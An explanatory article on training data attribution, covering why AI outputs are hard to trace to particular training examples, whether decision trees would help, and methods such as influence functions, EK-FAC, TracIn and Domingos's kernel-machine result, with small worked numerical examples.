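# Why AI outputs are hard to trace to training examples, and whether decision trees would help

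## What it means to trace an output to training examples

Training data attribution is the attempt to trace an AI model's output, wholly or partly, to particular items in its training data. Copyright holders want it because they hope to claim payment, and developers want it because a wrong answer may come from bad data. A common reply to both groups is that nobody can do it, because the models are probabilistic. The technology writers Loukides and O'Reilly (2023), for example, argued that when a chatbot writes the word "or", the word comes from a statistical choice among hundreds of thousands of candidates and not from Hamlet's soliloquy, even if "or" is also Hamlet's next word. The computer scientist Nicolas Papernot told Canadian members of parliament that tracing a prediction to the data behind it was "currently impossible, technically speaking" (openparliament.ca, 2024). Hohensinner,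 Mutlu and colleagues (2026) likewise wrote in their survey, *Tracing the Data Trail*, that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, cannot currently trace their output to its sources.

People usually contrast LLMs with decision trees, an older kind of model that works through a fixed series of tests. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a guide from the law firm Debevoise, says that a reviewer can inspect every branch of a tree, whereas an LLM's outputs are "probabilistic". The guide is about how a system reaches a decision, not which training examples lie behind it, but a reader could easily extend the contrast to training data and conclude that only a tree-like model's outputs could be traced to training examples. Whether that is right depends on what "trace" and "probabilistic" mean, and people use both words in several senses.

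### How networks and trees learn from examples

A training example is one item in the training data, such as a document, an image, or an old loan application labelled "repaid". A neural network, the kind of model behind chatbots and image generators, is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. The formula for a straight line has two, its slope and its intercept, while GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, has 175 billion.

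Training sets the model's weights. A loss function scores how wrong the model's prediction is on an example, with lower scores for better predictions. For each weight, the gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process many times, each time with the next example or small batch of examples.

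A model with a single weight can show what happens to training examples. Suppose it predicts y = w × x, the weight w starts at 1, and the loss is the squared error. The first training example is x = 2, y = 6. The model predicts 2, so the loss is (6 − 2)² = 16 and the gradient is −16. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises to 1.8. The next example is x = 1, y = 1. The model predicts 1.8, the gradient is 1.6, and the weight falls to 1.72. Training stops there, and the finished model is the number 1.72. Both examples affected that number, but neither is stored in it. Their order also mattered. If (1, 1) had come first, it would have fit the starting weight exactly and left it unchanged, and the model would have ended at 1.8. In a real network, each example changes many weights and each weight is changed by many examples, which is known as distributed representation.

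A decision tree learns differently, by choosing tests that separate training examples with different outcomes, such as borrowers who repaid their loans and borrowers who did not. It might test whether an applicant earns more than 30,000 a year and then, for those who do, whether they have ever missed a payment. Each applicant follows the branches that match their answers to an end point, called a leaf, which also contains the training examples with the same answers. If a new applicant reaches a leaf with ten past borrowers, seven of whom repaid, the tree gives a 0.7 probability of repayment. Anyone with access to the training data can list those ten borrowers, each of whom counts for a tenth of the average.

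### Four meanings of "trace"

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, complained that researchers use "attribution" for two unrelated jobs. One is finding sources that support what an output says, and the other is finding the training sources that influenced the model to produce it. It helps to split these further, into four:

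- The removal effect of an example is how much an output changes if someone leaves the example out and trains the model again. It is also called the leave-one-out effect.
- The additive share of an example is its term when someone writes the output as a sum with one term per training example.
- A text match is a training passage that shares wording with the output, with no claim that it caused the output.
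- A supporting document is a training document that states what the output says, whether or not it caused the output.

The removal effect has a simple formula. Write D for the whole training set, z for one example in it, and f for any number that one can measure on a trained model:

removal effect of z = f(trained on D) − f(trained on D without z)

For a language model, f might be the probability of "Walt Disney" after the words "Disneyland is named after". If that probability is 0.90 for the full training set and 0.87 for a model trained without z, the removal effect of z is 0.03. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines influence this way. Calculating the exact effect of one example may require repeating all of training (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*), so researchers mostly estimate it with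 shortcuts, of which the influence function is the best known. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) recommends keeping the quantity being estimated separate from the method that approximates it. A bad estimate of the removal effect is not evidence that the effect doesn't exist.

Removal effects and additive shares differ when training examples repeat each other. Suppose exactly two documents state some fact, and either one alone is enough for the model to learn it. Removing one document changes nothing, so each has a removal effect of zero, although removing both would erase the fact. An additive method still divides the full credit between them. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages what each document adds over every order in which the documents could join the training set. Only the document that comes first adds anything, and each comes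 first in half the orders, so each gets half the credit. Real training data contain a great deal of repetition, and Hammoudeh and Lowd note that related examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their individual effects. *Computational Copyright* (2023) argues for royalties that reflect how much each musician's tracks contributed to a generated song. Dividing a royalty payment this way requires shares that add up to the whole, which removal effects generally don't provide.

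The four can give very different results for the Disneyland sentence. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion weights on 365 million web passages, then ranked the passages by their estimated influence on particular completions. For "Disneyland is named after: Walt Disney", the top passage was about Gerlaw City, which was named after Robert Gerlaw, and it did not mention Disney. Presumably the passage strengthened a general pattern in which places share a name with a person. The ranking came from gradients, so it estimates the removal effect rather than measuring it. A supporting document would be a history of the park that explains its name. A text match could be a page about a primary school that "is named after Walt Disney", which shares five words in a row with the output but has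 nothing to do with the park. Additive shares would divide the output among all 365 million passages, including the Gerlaw City passage and the park histories, with small amounts for pages that merely helped the model learn English.

The same pattern appeared when Chang and colleagues compared their gradient method with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, on about 5,400 facts. Keyword search placed a passage stating the fact among its top ten results for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for the gradient method. To test influence, they then gave the finished model one extra training step on each retrieved passage. Passages from the gradient method raised the probability of the target answer by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for those from keyword search. This evidence is indirect, because the extra step was a substitute for retraining, which the researchers considered impractical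 at this scale. The gap also narrowed as models grew. Still, a document that states a fact may not be the one the model learned it from.

Text matches need the same caution. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes about four and a half seconds to search 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data for exact matches with a model's response. For instance, it can find web pages that contain the same sentence about the Space Needle and the 1962 World Fair as the response. Its developers warn against reading the matches as causes of the output, or even as evidence supporting it. Shared wording can also point to the wrong source. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tested this with decoy documents that keep the topic, the names and much of the wording of a real source but leave out the fact that answers the question. A method that detects only resemblance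 will rank those decoys highly.

### Three meanings of "probabilistic"

The most familiar kind of randomness enters at the moment of output. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program then draws one at random, as in Loukides and O'Reilly's example of the word "or". But the training data have their effect before the draw. For a given prompt and weights, the probabilities are fixed, so *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes an output as a probability that depends on the prompt, the weights and the training set. That probability can replace f in the formula for the removal effect. If two words each had a probability of one half, no training example explains which one was drawn. This gap is small, because a user can have the program always take the most probable token, and the output is then the same every time and no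 easier to trace.

Randomness in training also makes tracing harder. The weights usually start at random values and the program shuffles the order of the data, so two runs on identical data can give different models. In one experiment in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), pairs of short runs that differed only by a slight change to one starting weight disagreed on 7.0–7.5% of predictions. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues found that this sensitivity is strongest early in training and fades quickly.

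As a result, "f trained on D" is a spread of values rather than one number, and measuring the removal effect by subtracting one run from another mixes the effect of z with chance. *f-INE* (2025) reports that the scores from several standard influence methods shift when only the shuffling of the data changes. One can hold the random choices fixed, but the answer then applies only to that particular run. Or one can train many times with and without z and compare the two spreads, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose, but the answer then depends on which feature of the spread one compares. In a small demonstration of theirs, removing one example shifted the average prediction most, while removing a different one changed the distribution as a whole most. Removing the second example barely moved the average but made the predictions far more uncertain. The removal effect is still meaningful despite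 this randomness, but it is noisier and takes more computation to measure.

The remaining meaning of tracing is finding where a model stores what it learned from a particular work. A trained model is a learned probability distribution, and what it learned from any one work is spread across weights that it shares with everything else. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, a model's knowledge of a single work may extend over billions of parameters, and there seems to be no practical way to remove it. Hohensinner and colleagues make the related point that, by default, nothing in the weights links back to the data. Randomness doesn't cause this problem, though the problem is probably what most people have in mind when they call a model too probabilistic to trace. The one-weight model above involved no chance, and its final value of 1.72 still held no record of the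 two examples.

Probability therefore cannot distinguish a network from a tree. The loan tree also gave a probability, 0.7, and a program could use it to draw "repaid" or "not repaid" at random. The tree's output would then be as unpredictable as a chatbot's, but the same ten borrowers would still be in the leaf. The Debevoise contrast combines two differences, whether outputs are fixed or random and how the model stores what it learned from the examples. Only the second affects tracing. A tree has separate storage, at least in its leaves, meaning that an identifiable part of the model depends on identifiable examples. An ordinary network lacks this separation.

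Proving that an example was in the training set is different from tracing an output to it. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* treats such proof as a statistical testing problem.

There are three main views on tracing. The first is that it requires separately stored examples, so developers must build a model to keep its sources apart from the start. The second is that ordinary networks are enough, because the removal effect is well defined for them and researchers can calculate it, at least approximately. The third is that many outputs have no single source, because the effect of any one example on a given output shrinks as the training set grows. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) calls this shrinking effect attribution decay.

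## The case that tracing needs separately stored examples

No well-known paper seems to argue explicitly that only something like a decision tree could trace its outputs to training examples. People mostly make this claim in passing. Some published work makes related arguments, but the best of them have little to do with trees.

The law firm Holland & Knight (2023) wrote that engineers can watch ordinary software run, command by command, and get a complete audit trail from input to output, whereas a generative AI model obstructs that view. But such an audit trail starts only when somebody uses the program. If a bank's software rejects everyone who earns less than 30,000 a year, the trail shows that the rule applied to a particular applicant. It doesn't show which past defaults, the equivalent of training examples, led the bank to adopt the rule.

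The computer scientist Jaron Lanier also used a tree to explain AI, in a 2024 New Yorker essay that Bownds (2024) quotes at length in *How AI's GPT engines work*. Lanier's tree represents a neural network, not a decision tree. Layers of numbers form the trunk, photos of cats and dogs go in underneath, and the answer appears in the canopy. Lanier notes that changing a number in one layer might cause changes in others, so his tree's outputs are also hard to trace to training examples.

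### The addition problem

OpenMined, a non-profit that wants data owners to control how AI systems use their data, makes the most developed argument that tracing needs separately stored examples in a 2025 position paper, *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*. OpenMined argues that sources get lost because training adds their effects together. The numbers 1 and 6 add up to 7, but so do 2 and 5, so someone who sees only the 7 can't tell which pair produced it. In each training batch, if one example would raise a weight by 1 and another by 6, the program raises it by 7 and normally discards the two separate numbers. The next batch then changes the weight again.

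The one-weight model from the previous section supports this argument. Its final weight of 1.72 came from two examples, (2, 6) and (1, 1), but the single example (1, 8.2) would have produced the same weight. The model would have predicted 1, the gradient would have been −14.4, and a step of 0.05 would have moved the weight from 1 to 1.72. The two finished models are identical even though their training sets have no example in common, so nobody could work out from the finished model alone which data it came from.

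OpenMined adds that there are too many routes from the data to an output for anyone to follow. An example can change any weight, and the changed weights then affect every later step. OpenMined says the number of routes grows as (w × n)^t for w weights, n examples and t training steps. Even a toy network with 1,000 weights, 1,000 examples and ten steps would have 10^60 routes. OpenMined's web article *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* states the conclusion most strongly, claiming that standard AI systems "mathematically delete information linking source and prediction", so looking for sources afterwards with influence functions can't solve the problem.

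In a popular version of the argument, Loukides and O'Reilly wrote that the novelist George R. R. Martin wouldn't find his books if he searched the trillion or so parameters of GPT-4. Axel Brando, a researcher at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, reached a similar conclusion in a briefing for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, *Technological Aspects of Generative AI in the Context of Copyright* (2025). Brando compares a trained model to a rubber sheet that every training point pulls a little, and describes a "traceability gap". The gap comes partly from shared weights and partly from random training batches, which make training hard to reverse. The system also doesn't credit particular examples the way a scholarly article cites its sources.

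However, Brando attributes the gap to current design choices and says that research could close it in principle. Loukides and O'Reilly also thought that developers could build a system that keeps its sources.

### OpenMined's remedy

OpenMined wants to replace some of the addition with concatenation, or keeping items side by side. A program that stores the pair (1, 6) keeps both numbers visible and can still add them later. OpenMined accepts that a network can't keep everything separate, because mixing is part of what makes it powerful. An image classifier, for example, combines features for ears and fur to recognise particular animals.

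The proposal therefore divides a model's knowledge in two. Grammar, arithmetic and other skills that appear throughout the data would stay in ordinary shared weights. Nobody would trace them, but OpenMined thinks this matters less because nobody owns English grammar. Knowledge that comes from particular sources, such as one company's manufacturing process, would go into separate parts of the model, which OpenMined hopes to divide by source.

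To separate the two kinds of knowledge, OpenMined suggests differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit how much any one source can change a model. The training program might cap the size of each gradient and add random noise. Information that many sources share remains, while information from a single source tends to disappear. Privacy engineers want to remove that information, but OpenMined would redirect it to the part that belongs to its source. The model would use these parts when answering a question, and a data owner could decline to take part in a given answer. Some existing models already keep sources apart, including retrieval models and Provenance Networks. A later section describes them and why they may be less accurate.

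OpenMined admits that the full plan rests on three untested hypotheses. The first is that privacy filters can separate common knowledge from source-specific knowledge inside a neural network. The second is that the source-specific knowledge can then be divided by source. The third is that the parts from different sources can be combined efficiently when the model needs several of them.

The filtering step looks the weakest. OpenMined's examples of source-specific knowledge include the capital of France and the rules of chess, but each appears in an enormous number of documents. A filter that passes on whatever many sources share would presumably send both to the shared weights, where they would be as hard to trace as before. The filter could also mistakenly let a fact from a single source into the shared weights, and switching off that source's part would then no longer remove its influence.

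### What a developer can recompute

The addition problem applies only to someone who has the finished model but no record of its training. A developer who kept the training data, the starting weights and the order of the examples has much more information. For the one-weight model, that record would show that the weight started at 1, rose by 0.8 after (2, 6) and fell by 0.08 after (1, 1), ending at 1.72.

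With it, the developer can calculate both additive shares and removal effects. Suppose that the model receives a new input, x = 3, and predicts 3 × 1.72 = 5.16. The starting weight contributes 3 to that prediction, the first example contributes 2.4 and the second contributes −0.24. These are additive shares, and together with the starting 3 they add up to the output. To find the removal effects, the developer trains again without each example:

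| Training examples | Final weight | Prediction for x = 3 | Removal effect of the missing example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 1.72 | 5.16 | – |
| Only (1, 1) | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.16 |
| Only (2, 6) | 1.80 | 5.40 | −0.24 |

The first example, (2, 6), has an additive share of 2.4 but a removal effect of 2.16. The two differ because (1, 1) lowered the weight only because (2, 6) had raised it, so removing (2, 6) also removes that decrease.

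OpenMined's claim that addition deletes the link to the source is therefore true of the weights but not of the developer's files. OpenMined also misdescribes influence functions, which start from the training examples and use each one's gradient rather than trying to read the sources out of the weights. OpenMined is right that the resulting estimates still have unsolved problems, but that doesn't mean the information is gone.

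A computer can often add up the effects of many routes without listing them, so the number of routes isn't decisive either. Ordinary training depends on this. A network with 20 layers of 100 units has 100^20, or 10^40, routes that pass through one unit in each layer. To calculate a gradient, the program combines the effects of all these routes by working backwards one layer at a time, through only about 190,000 connections. In principle, the same method can continue back through the training steps.

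Anyone who can rerun training with the same starting weights and the same batches doesn't need to reverse it, which Brando points out is hard. An exact repeat takes some care, because a computer may round differently when it adds the same numbers in a different order. MAGIC, a method covered in the next section, relies on recomputing a training run.

Tracing a decision tree's output to training examples also requires the training data. A saved tree normally contains its tests and a value for each leaf, such as 0.7, but not the names of the borrowers. Seven repaid loans out of ten give 0.7, and so do 70 out of 100. Someone with only the saved tree therefore faces the same difficulty as someone who sees only the 7 in OpenMined's sum. With the old loan applications as well, they could run each one through the tests and quickly find which ones end up in that leaf.

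### Cost and access

Recomputing often requires too much storage or computation to be practical. A record of how each passage changed each weight would take up about 5.8 billion gigabytes, at two bytes per number, for the 8-billion-weight model that Chang and colleagues trained on 365 million passages. Retraining the model without each passage in turn would avoid storing this record but would require 365 million training runs.

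People outside the company have a more basic problem. IBM's *Untraceable attribution risk for AI* warns that without access to the training data, source attribution may be severely limited or impossible. Publishing the weights doesn't fix this, because a novelist who downloads them gets the combined result of training but not the separate examples that went into it. Brando explains that copyright holders therefore struggle to show that a particular output drew on their work, and any payment has to depend on aggregate estimates instead of direct proof. Even the developer may not know whom to pay, because people who collect training data often fail to preserve information about where it came from, as OpenMined points out.

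OpenMined also wants data owners to be able to decide which predictions their data support. A calculation that only the developer can run doesn't give them that power. In 2026, OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* again proposed source-specific control, as an alternative to both models that a provider controls and models that anyone can download. Separate storage would help provide this control even if the developer could already calculate the effect of every removal. Cost and control are therefore better arguments for separate storage than the claim that ordinary networks destroy the information needed for tracing.

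### Networks that are already decision trees

Branching alone doesn't make a model's outputs traceable to training examples. Many neural networks are mathematically equivalent to decision trees, yet their outputs are still hard to trace. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) describes this equivalence. It is easiest to see in networks with a common kind of unit called a ReLU, which calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Checking whether the sum is positive works like a yes-or-no test in a tree.

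Take a network that scores loan applicants using two ReLU units. Let x₁ be an applicant's income and x₂ their savings, both in tens of thousands:

- Unit A = max(0, x₁ − 3), which is on when income exceeds 30,000.
- Unit B = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 5), which is on when income and savings together exceed 50,000.
- Score = 1 + 2A + B.

There are four combinations of on and off. Within each one, the score follows a simple linear formula:

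| Unit A | Unit B | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| off | off | 1 |
| on | off | 2x₁ − 5 |
| off | on | x₁ + x₂ − 4 |
| on | on | 3x₁ + x₂ − 10 |

This is a decision tree with two tests and four leaves. An applicant with an income of 40,000 and savings of 30,000 turns both units on, so the last row gives a score of 12 + 3 − 10 = 5. The original network gives the same answer, 1 + 2 + 2 = 5.

In a network with more layers, the result of one test can change the next, as in an ordinary tree. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) gives a small example. The first unit tests whether x₁ − x₂ + 1 is at least zero. If the first test fails, the second unit tests whether −4x₁ + x₂ + 4 is at least zero. If the first test passes, the second unit tests whether −3x₂ + 8 is at least zero. Adding four times the first unit's output to −4x₁ + x₂ + 4 gives −3x₂ + 8,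 so the network derives both versions of the second test from one stored set of weights.

A network with n units can have up to 2^n patterns, so the tree can have up to 2^n leaves. That is about a million leaves for 20 units and about 2 × 10^90 for 300. The actual number may be lower because some combinations of tests contradict each other, but writing out the whole tree quickly becomes impractical as units are added.

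The exact result also depends on the type of network. Lee and Jaakkola proved equivalence for "locally constant networks", a special design whose output is a fixed value in each region. The tree for an ordinary ReLU network has a formula in each leaf instead. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) developed RENTT, which converts several kinds of network exactly, including some designs for images and sequences. It can only approximate units whose output follows a smooth curve, and they warn that it may still scale badly on image tasks. The exact result doesn't cover modern language models, because they generally use smooth units and also multiply parts of the input by one another.

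Even an exact tree may be hard to read. Each test in a converted network can weigh many features at once, so Monke and colleagues say the trees may be too complex to understand. Restricting each test to one feature, such as income, can make the tree even harder to read, because it may lead to an intractably large number of rules (*A Survey of Neural Trees*, 2022).

### Why the equivalence does not restore tracing

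A readable tree still wouldn't solve the problem, because the leaves of a converted network share multipliers. Suppose the loan network trains on one more applicant, who turns both units on, and this raises the multiplier on unit A from 2 to 2.1. The formula changes in that applicant's leaf and also in the leaf for people who turn on only unit A. Someone in that second leaf, with an income of 40,000 and savings of 5,000, would now score 3.1 instead of 3. This would happen even if no applicant in the training data had ever landed in the second leaf, in which case a search there for the source of the score would find no examples.

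In the original loan tree, adding a borrower to one leaf changes only that leaf's average, as long as the tests stay the same. An empty leaf has no data to calculate a value from. Lee and Jaakkola say their networks have an advantage here because they can give sensible values to leaves that no training example reaches.

Their experiments show how common such leaves can be. They tried trees with up to 12 levels of tests, which can have 4,096 leaves. One of their datasets, Bace, contains only 1,513 molecules. Even if every molecule had its own leaf, a tree with all 4,096 leaves would have 2,583 empty ones. The real number would be higher, because the researchers held back some molecules for testing and several molecules can share a leaf.

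Sharing weights also improved the predictions. On Bace, the network scored 0.839 and CART, a standard way of growing decision trees, scored 0.652, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. As the researchers added levels on a larger dataset about HIV, the other tree methods soon began to fit quirks of the training data, while the network kept improving. Lee and Jaakkola attribute this to the small number of shared weights. These weights let the network apply what it learns from one group of examples to another, but they also make the leaves useless for tracing.

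So tracing by looking up examples needs separate storage. A decision tree provides this, but so do some methods that don't use a branching series of tests. The nearest-neighbour method keeps all the training examples and answers a new case by finding the most similar ones, so anyone with the stored examples can list those behind a given prediction. OpenMined describes this as perfect attribution. The image generator in MIT's article consists of many smaller components, each with its own slice of the training data. Researchers can switch off the components trained on a given image to see what the generator would do without it.

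## The case that influence can be calculated in ordinary networks

Researchers who build attribution methods accept that training mixes the effects of many examples in the same weights. They think tracing is still possible, though it takes a lot of computation and gives approximate results, because a developer with the training data can work out how an output would change if an example were missing. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that finding the exact answer for a network with several layers can be NP-complete in the worst case, which means nobody knows how to do it quickly in general. An estimate is often good enough. Some methods get one by retraining the model on different subsets of the data, and others use gradients to avoid most or all of the retraining.

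The gradient methods grew out of statistics. One wildly wrong measurement can pull a fitted straight line far from the other points, and statisticians wanted to find such measurements without refitting the line once for every measurement. One of their tools was the influence function, which Koh and Liang (2017) applied to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

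### Deriving the influence function

Suppose that training has found the weights with the lowest possible average loss over n examples. The gradient of the average loss is zero there, because any remaining slope would mean that a small step could still lower the loss. The derivation works out what happens when one example, z, counts for slightly more:

1. Add a small extra amount, ε, of z's loss to the average. If g_z is the gradient of z's loss, the total gradient at the old weights is now ε × g_z instead of zero, so the old weights are no longer the best ones.
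2. Move the weights by a small amount, Δ. This changes the gradient of the average loss by about H × Δ, where H is the Hessian, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move.
3. At the new best weights the total gradient must be zero again, so H × Δ + ε × g_z = 0. The weights have therefore moved by Δ = −ε × H⁻¹ × g_z, where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian.
4. Multiply this movement by g_test, the gradient of the loss on a test example, to get the change in the test loss.

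Dividing that change by ε gives the influence function:

influence of z on the test loss = −g_test × H⁻¹ × g_z

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n. The formula uses only the finished model and the training data, so it requires no retraining.

The one-weight model y = w × x shows how well this works. This time there are 100 training examples, 50 copies of (2, 6) and 50 copies of (1, 1), and training continues until the loss reaches its minimum, at w = 2.6. The Hessian is a single number, 5, and the gradient for (1, 1) is 3.2. Removing one copy of (1, 1) should therefore raise the weight by (1/100) × 3.2/5 = 0.0064. For a test example with x = 3 and y = 9, the gradient is −7.2, so the formula predicts that the test loss will fall by 0.0461. When the model is retrained without that copy, the loss falls by 0.0459.

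The formula is much less reliable when one example makes up a large part of the data:

| Training data | Example removed | Estimated new weight | Weight after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 copies of each | One (1, 1) | 2.6064 | 2.6064 |
| 50 copies of each | One (2, 6) | 2.5936 | 2.5935 |
| One copy of each | (1, 1) | 2.92 | 3.00 |
| One copy of each | (2, 6) | 2.28 | 1.00 |

In the last row, removing (2, 6) takes away half the data, but the derivation assumed a tiny change.

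### What the Hessian does and why it is too large

With one weight, the Hessian is the curvature of the loss. With p weights, it is a p-by-p table whose entries each measure how much the gradient for one weight changes when another weight moves. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the other examples' "resistance" to the removal of z. If moving the weights in some direction would sharply raise the loss on the other examples, z can't have much influence in that direction.

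They showed why the Hessian matters with a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left the Hessian out of the formula, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model recognise a particular test image of a 7, and every image of a 1 seemed to hurt. But many of the 7s also hurt, which visual resemblance alone wouldn't have revealed. The model treated these 7s as very different from the test image, so training on them lowered the probability it gave to the test image being a 7.

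For the 8-billion-weight model that Chang and colleagues studied, the Hessian would have 6.4 × 10^19 entries. Storing it at two bytes per entry would take 128 billion gigabytes, and inverting it would take roughly 5 × 10^29 operations.

Koh and Liang avoided writing out the table. The formula needs only H⁻¹ × g_test, a list with one number per weight. A computer can multiply the Hessian by such a list about as quickly as it can calculate a gradient, and by repeating this it can approximate the required list increasingly closely. The developer does this once for each test example. Each training example's influence then takes one more gradient and one multiplication to calculate.

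They tested the estimates on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For a test digit that the model got wrong, they took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence and removed them one at a time, retraining the model after each removal. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. A faster version, which sampled 5,000 of the 55,000 training images at random in each of ten repeats, was also accurate.

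That model was a logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single lowest point, as the derivation requires. A neural network's loss surface can have many low points, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. The surface may then curve downwards in some directions, and the formula no longer has a clear meaning. Koh and Liang replaced the surface with a bowl-shaped approximation and reported that the estimates were still useful for a small image network. To check the estimates, they removed each image and continued training from the finished weights for 30,000 steps, which was an easier check than retraining from scratch. Later studies found serious failures even in small networks.

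### Simplifying the Hessian for language models

EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, approximates the Hessian with much smaller tables. It ignores interactions between weights in different layers, which leaves one block per layer. It then approximates each block by combining two smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full block would have a trillion entries, while the two smaller tables have a million each. EK-FAC also corrects the amount of curvature in each direction and adds a small constant, known as damping, to prevent enormous estimates where the curvature is close to zero.

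Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) were the first to use EK-FAC for influence functions and to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million weights. Their four models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* had about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. The influence patterns varied so much with model size that they weren't sure how far their conclusions applied to the even larger model behind the AI assistant whose responses they were analysing.

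Their study has two limits that matter for tracing. First, they checked the estimates against the proximal Bregman response function rather than by retraining. This function describes how a finished model would respond to a change in one example's importance if it had to stay close to its current weights and predictions. An estimate can match it well and still differ from the effect of removing the example. Second, they analysed models before fine-tuning, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. As they explain, their results concern how a response became part of the model's initial repertoire. The results don't explain why the finished assistant gives that response rather than another.

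Other researchers soon used the same approach on openly available models. *Usable XAI* (2024) describes an implementation for four models, the largest being the 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA2. As in Koh and Liang's method, the program processes the output once and reuses the result for every training example.

The amount of computation depends heavily on the choice of approximation. On a small language model with about 1.6 million analysed weights, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) compared EK-FAC with the Arnoldi method, which keeps only the directions where the Hessian's curvature is greatest. The Arnoldi estimates were poor, although each comparison between a training example and an output took about 120 times as much computation as with EK-FAC. The same experiments suggest that leaving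 out the weights in the model's attention layers, which relate words to one another, could save computation. These weights were 25% of the total but accounted for only 14.5% of the influence. Leaving them out reduced EK-FAC's accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523.

### Adding up the steps of training

Another approach, which needs no Hessian, follows the training run and credits each example with the change in the model's loss on a test example when the model trained on it. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) developed this into a method called TracIn.

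In its ideal form, TracIn records how much the loss on a test example falls at every step that uses a given training example. The short training run from earlier, in which the weight went from 1 to 1.8 and then to 1.72, gives these figures for the test example (3, 9):

| Training step | Test loss before | Test loss after | Credit | TracIn's gradient estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 6) | 36.00 | 12.96 | 23.04 | 28.80 |
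| (1, 1) | 12.96 | 14.75 | −1.79 | −1.73 |

The credits add up exactly to the total fall in the test loss. Garima and colleagues call examples with positive credit "proponents" and those with negative credit "opponents".

The ideal version is impractical because the developer would have to know during training which outputs people will later want to trace. It also offers no obvious way to split the change in loss among the examples in a batch. TracIn therefore estimates each credit by multiplying the step size by the gradient for the training example and the gradient for the test example. A batch's gradient is the average of its members' gradients, so the estimated credit is easy to split among them. In the table, the estimate for the first step is too high because the weight moved a long way, while the estimate for the smaller second step is close. On a network with 240,000 weights trained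 on MNIST, the estimated and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978.

Even this estimate requires replaying the whole run, so the practical version of TracIn adds up the gradient products at a few checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The choice of checkpoints affects the results. In a test with mislabelled photographs, an early checkpoint picked out more deer and frogs, while a later one picked out more trucks, probably because the model learned to recognise them at different times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy.

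The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. Garima and colleagues gave 10% of the training images wrong labels, then ranked every image by its estimated influence on the model's loss on that same image. A mislabelled image should rank highly, since little else in the data would teach the model its wrong label. TracIn ranked more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the top fifth, while influence functions and another older method ranked fewer than half of them there. This is useful for finding bad labels, but it doesn't test whether the scores match the effect of removing an image and retraining the model.

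Garima and colleagues think TracIn has an advantage over removal effects when the data contain copies, because it credits each copy. But TracIn counts only the immediate effect of each step, while a removal effect also includes how an early example such as (2, 6) changes the later steps.

### The network as a weighted sum of its examples

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved a more general result about adding up training steps. A kernel machine is a model that keeps its training examples and compares each new input with them using a measure of similarity, called a kernel. Domingos showed that the output of a network trained by gradient descent has the same form:

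output for x = starting output + a₁ × K(x, x₁) + a₂ × K(x, x₂) + …

Each training example contributes one term. K(x, x₁) measures how similarly the model's outputs for x and x₁ respond to changes in the weights, added up over the training run. The multiplier a₁ depends on how wrong the model was about x₁ during training.

For the one-weight model, the similarity of two inputs is their product. With x = 3 and the first training example, (2, 6), the similarity is 3 × 2 = 6. The model predicted 2 when the answer was 6, so the slope of the loss was 2 × (2 − 6) = −8. Multiplying 6 by 8 and the step size of 0.05 gives 2.4. The same calculation for (1, 1) gives −0.24. These are the additive shares found earlier by following the weight. Domingos's theorem extends this arithmetic to networks with any number of layers.

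The result contradicts the claim that an ordinary network's output has no mathematical connection to individual examples, because every training example contributes an additive share to every output. Domingos also thinks the theorem makes networks much easier to interpret, because it shows that the weights are a superposition, or sum, of the training examples. But calculating the shares requires the training data and the path the weights took during training, so someone who has only the weights still faces OpenMined's addition problem.

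An example's share also differs from the effect of removing it, since every other example helped to determine that path. Under the theorem, a network still differs from an ordinary kernel machine, which has a fixed multiplier for each stored example. Domingos notes that the multipliers here change with the input, so no single list of examples and their importance would work for every output. The sum also includes all the training examples, with no guarantee that a few of them account for most of it.

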